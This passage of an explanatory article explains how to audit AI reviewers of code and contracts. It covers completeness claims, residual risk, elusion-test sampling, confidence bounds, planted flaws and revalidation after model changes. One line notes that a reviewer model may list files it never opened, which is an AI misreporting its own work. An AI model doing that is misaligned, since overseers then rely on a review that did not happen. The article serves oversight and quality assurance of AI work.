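| Not examined | The payment library, the database settings | Schedule 4 (a scanned drawing), the master agreement |
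| Flaws sought | Logic errors, missing permission checks, data loss | Missing required clauses, contradictions, wrong cross-references, misused defined terms |
| Flaws not sought | Slow code, style, missing tests | Price, tax, whether the deal is fair |
| Result | No findings of medium severity or above | Four findings, all fixed, and none in a second review |
| Recall on the test set | 66 of 120 past bugs in this codebase, 55% (46–64%) | 146 of 200 flaws in 50 past contracts, 73% (65–79%) |
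| False alarms on the test set | 16 of 200 sound changes, 8% (5–13%) | 0.8 wrong findings per contract |
| Version | Reviewer A 3.2, prompt 14, tested November 2026 | Reviewer B 2.0, prompt 6, tested November 2026 |
| Residual risk | 3 of 300 cleared changes were flawed, 1.0%, upper bound 2.6% | 21 of 60 cleared contracts were flawed, 35%, upper bound 46% |

Most readers need only two or three sentences and a link to the table. For the code change, the sentences could be: "The review found no logic errors, missing permission checks or data loss in the six changed files. It did not cover the payment library. In our last audit, about 1% of changes with a clean review had a flaw of these kinds, and the true figure is probably below 2.6%."

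The contract's residual risk is the chance that at least one flaw remains anywhere in the contract, so it can be high even when the reviewer catches 73% of flaws. If contracts have 1.6 flaws on average, scattered at random, a reviewer with 73% recall will leave at least one flaw in about 35% of them. A lawyer who sees only "no further issues" cannot tell how high this risk is.

The residual risk applies to a group of similar items. If a contract is much longer than any in the audit, or in another language, the team should state in the claim that no one has measured the risk for such contracts. A team that hasn't done an audit can get an upper figure by putting pessimistic values into the residual-risk formula. For the code reviewer, a recall of 46%, a false alarm rate of 13% and a prevalence of at most 5% give an upper figure of 3.2%.

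Software should fill in the first two rows from the reviewer's logs, since a model may list files that it never opened. It should also tie the claim to one version of the work. CrossAudit, the tool that Dong studied, does this with a receipt for each review that passes. The receipt identifies the version of the files and of the review instructions, and includes a digital fingerprint of the findings. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered the findings.

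No professional or legal rule appears to specify what an AI reviewer's owner must show before calling a review complete. The nearest practice comes from American lawsuits, where each side searches its files for documents relevant to the case. The search is meant to be reasonable, not perfect, and *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) says confidence that a search was reasonable depends mainly on recall. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a federal court in Illinois issued a detailed order on how the parties should search. According to CloudNine, a company that sells document-search software, the order included a protocol for validating the results.

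### Why checking flagged items can't measure recall

Many teams judge a reviewer by its findings. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 2,200 code changes in three months and flags 200, and people confirm real flaws in 30 of them. The reviewer's precision, the share of flagged items that are flawed, is 15%. That figure, like the error rates vendors publish, leaves out any flaws in the other 2,000 changes.

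Pooling several reviewers' findings doesn't solve the problem, because they can all pass the same flawed item. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a search for relevant studies among 1,131 records. Four screening methods, run by people or models, rejected 209 of them, and nobody read those studies in full. A later run with GPT-5.4 selected 13 of the 209. On a second look, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but two should have gone forward for a full reading.

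An auditor can estimate what a reviewer missed by examining some work regardless of what the reviewer reported. *ABCD-LINK* (2025) had people judge the links between documents that software suggested, which gave no estimate of the links the software had missed. The study then had people label every link in about a tenth of the material and measured recall on that part.

### The elusion test

The elusion test uses a sampling method from legal document review. Experts examine a random sample of the items marked clean, and the share with a flaw is an estimate of the residual risk.

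Suppose the team in the example draws 300 of its 2,000 clean changes, and the experts find no flaws. Some of the other 1,700 could still be flawed. If a share p of clean changes were flawed, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be about (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is 1.0%, so the 95% upper bound is 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same bound. At 1.0%, 20 of the 2,000 clean changes would be flawed, so the reviewer may have caught only 30 of 50 flawed changes, a recall of 60%.

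Now suppose the experts find three flawed changes. The estimated residual risk is 3 / 300, or 1%, which means about 20 missed flaws among the 2,000 changes. With the 30 already caught, recall is about 30 / 50, or 60%. The upper bound on the residual risk is 2.6%, or about 52 missed flaws, so recall may be as low as 30 / 82, or 37%.

For x flawed items in a sample of n, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x) gives the upper bound. The table shows some results.

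| Clean items examined | No flaws found | 1 flawed item | 3 flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

These bounds are slightly too high when the sample is a large part of the whole. If 300 changes sampled from a total of 2,000 have no flaws, the exact upper bound is 18 flawed changes instead of 20.

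Small samples tend to overestimate a reviewer's recall. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a search that retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others among the 100,000 it doesn't retrieve, so true recall is 25%. If people check 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the estimate of recall averages 31%. About 5% of the time, the unretrieved sample includes no relevant documents, and estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own work this way have an incentive to keep the sample small. A completeness claim should therefore include the confidence bound as well as the estimate.

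A standard sample size can also make recall seem more precisely measured than it is. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) mentions an "odd fixation" in the legal field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. But that margin applies to the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that the margin on recall can be several times larger. For example, suppose a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 100,000 documents unretrieved, and a sample of 2,400 unretrieved documents contains 24 relevant ones. Estimated recall is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 61%.

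### From residual risk to recall

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) proves an identity that links the two measures. The paper studies how to choose which of a model's answers to send for human review, but the argument applies to any reviewer that flags some items and passes the rest.

Take N items, a share p of which are flawed. The reviewer flags a share q of all the items and catches a share r of the flawed ones. There are pN flawed items, and the reviewer misses (1 − r)pN of them. These are all among the (1 − q)N items that it passed. Dividing one by the other gives

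residual risk = p(1 − r) / (1 − q)

This agrees with the earlier residual-risk formula, because 1 − q is the share of clean reviews. It is often easier to use, since a team can count how many items its reviewer flags without knowing the false alarm rate. Solving for recall gives

r = 1 − residual risk × (1 − q) / p

In the example, the reviewer flagged 200 of 2,200 changes, so q is 9.1%. About 50 changes were flawed, so p is 2.3%. With a residual risk of 1%, recall is 60%, as before.

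Once p and q are fixed, recall and residual risk can each be calculated from the other, so a vendor that advertises both has given only one independent piece of evidence. By the same identity, a given gain in recall reduces residual risk more when flaws are common. Gulati and Wunder compared two ways of picking the 5% of mathematics answers most likely to be wrong: the model's own yes-or-no judgement and a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For Gemma 3 12B, on a set where 6.1% of answers were wrong, using the classifier instead of the model's judgement raised recall by 22.5 percentage points and cut residual risk by 1.4 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, on a harder set where 49.4% were wrong, it raised recall by only 2.1 points but still cut residual risk by 1.1 points.

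### The cost when flaws are rare

The elusion test can bound residual risk with a fairly small sample, but proving high recall takes a much larger one when flaws are rare. Suppose the team wants to show that its reviewer caught at least 90% of the flaws. With 30 caught, it must rule out four or more misses among the 2,000 clean changes. To do that at the 95% level, experts would have to examine about 1,050 of those changes and find no flaws. At half an hour each, that is 525 hours, compared with 150 hours for a sample of 300. A reviewer that missed only three flaws would meet the 90% target but fail this test about nine times out of ten, because the sample would usually include at least one of the three.

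For most teams, the practical approach is to bound residual risk with a random sample and measure recall on a test set of known flaws. If the two results disagree, the flaws in the test set are probably easier or harder to find than the real ones.

A team can also examine more of the work that could do the most harm. It divides the clean items into risk groups, draws a random sample from each, and calculates a result for each group. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 clean changes affect payments or permissions. Experts examine 200 of these and find six flaws, then examine 100 of the other 1,600 and find none.

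| Group | Clean changes | Examined | Flawed | Estimated flaws in group | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and permissions | 400 | 200 | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| Everything else | 1,600 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47 |

The best estimate of the total is 12. Pooling the samples would give 6 / 300, or 2%, and a wrong total of 40, because the risky changes make up two-thirds of the sample but only a fifth of the work. The table also shows that concentrating on risky changes leaves a loose bound on the rest. That tradeoff is sensible if a flaw in the larger group would do little damage. Items from every group must still have a chance of selection, or the audit can't show whether the team has misjudged which changes are risky.

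### Experts who miss flaws

The arithmetic so far assumes that experts find every flaw in the sample. If they catch only 70%, the three flaws they found imply about 4.3 in the sample and 29 among all the clean changes. Recall is then about 51% instead of 60%, and it may be as low as 29%. A clean sample of 300 would give an upper bound of 1.4% instead of 1.0%.

The team can estimate how much its experts miss by planting flaws in the sample without telling them which items have one. Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate. If the experts find 14, their true recall could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, and it could be lower still for real flaws that are harder to see than the planted ones.

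Experts can also call sound work flawed. An expert who does this for 1% of items will report about three false misses in a sample of 300, as many as the real ones in the example. A second expert should therefore confirm every flaw the first reports. Neither should know that the AI passed the items, since a clean review makes people more likely to accept work. Hiding the AI's verdicts and mixing in some items it flagged keeps the experts from knowing which ones passed.

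Experts may also disagree about what counts as a flaw, and measured recall then depends on whose opinion the team uses. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) reexamined a case study in which a generative AI tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents, compared with 64.4% for older software combined with human reviewers. The people involved disagreed about what was relevant, and only the older process let human reviewers remove documents the software had selected. When both systems followed the same rule about who made the final decision, the difference nearly disappeared. An audit should use written definitions that the experts agreed on in advance, and the people who write the reviewer's prompt should not also judge its misses.

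### Planted flaws in live work

An elusion test may take weeks, so a team also needs a faster warning that its reviewer has got worse. Each month, the team can plant a few flaws in ordinary-looking changes or contracts and count how many the reviewer catches. Unlike a separate test set, this checks the whole production system, including accidental changes to settings and reviews that time out.

A reviewer that normally catches 55% of the planted flaws should find about 11 of 20. It would find six or fewer by chance only about 2% of the time, so a result that low is a good reason to investigate. A small drop would go unnoticed, because 20 flaws are too few to distinguish a recall of 55% from one of 45%.

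The team should draw the planted flaws from real past bugs where possible, and replace them regularly so that nobody tunes the prompt to catch them. It must remove them before anyone merges or signs the work. It must also leave them out of its counts of real flaws, or the estimate of prevalence will be too high.

### Retesting after a change

Dong's comparison of models showed that recall measured with one model doesn't carry over to the next. Recall can also change with the prompt, the files the reviewer can open, or the rule for what it reports. Gulati and Wunder's classifier got worse at ranking answers in all six cases where they trained it on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another. In five of the six, the model's own simple judgement did better than the classifier. The two sets also differed in technical settings, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but Gulati and Wunder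 advise revalidating after any change to the model, the data or the way it runs.

After a change to the reviewer, the team should rerun its test set and compare the results flaw by flaw. Suppose the old version caught 66 of 120 past bugs and the new one catches 72, including 15 that the old one missed, but misses 9 that the old one caught. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the claim should give the new figure with its interval and not describe the reviewer as improved. The team should also look at the nine newly missed bugs, because the new version may have become worse at catching one kind.

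The old elusion test doesn't apply to the new version either, because it sampled work the old version had passed. Until the team has audited enough of the new version's clean reviews, it should fill in the last row of the template with a pessimistic figure from the formula and note that no audit supports the figure yet. If a vendor can update the model without notice, the team should record the version with every review and test the model with planted flaws more often.
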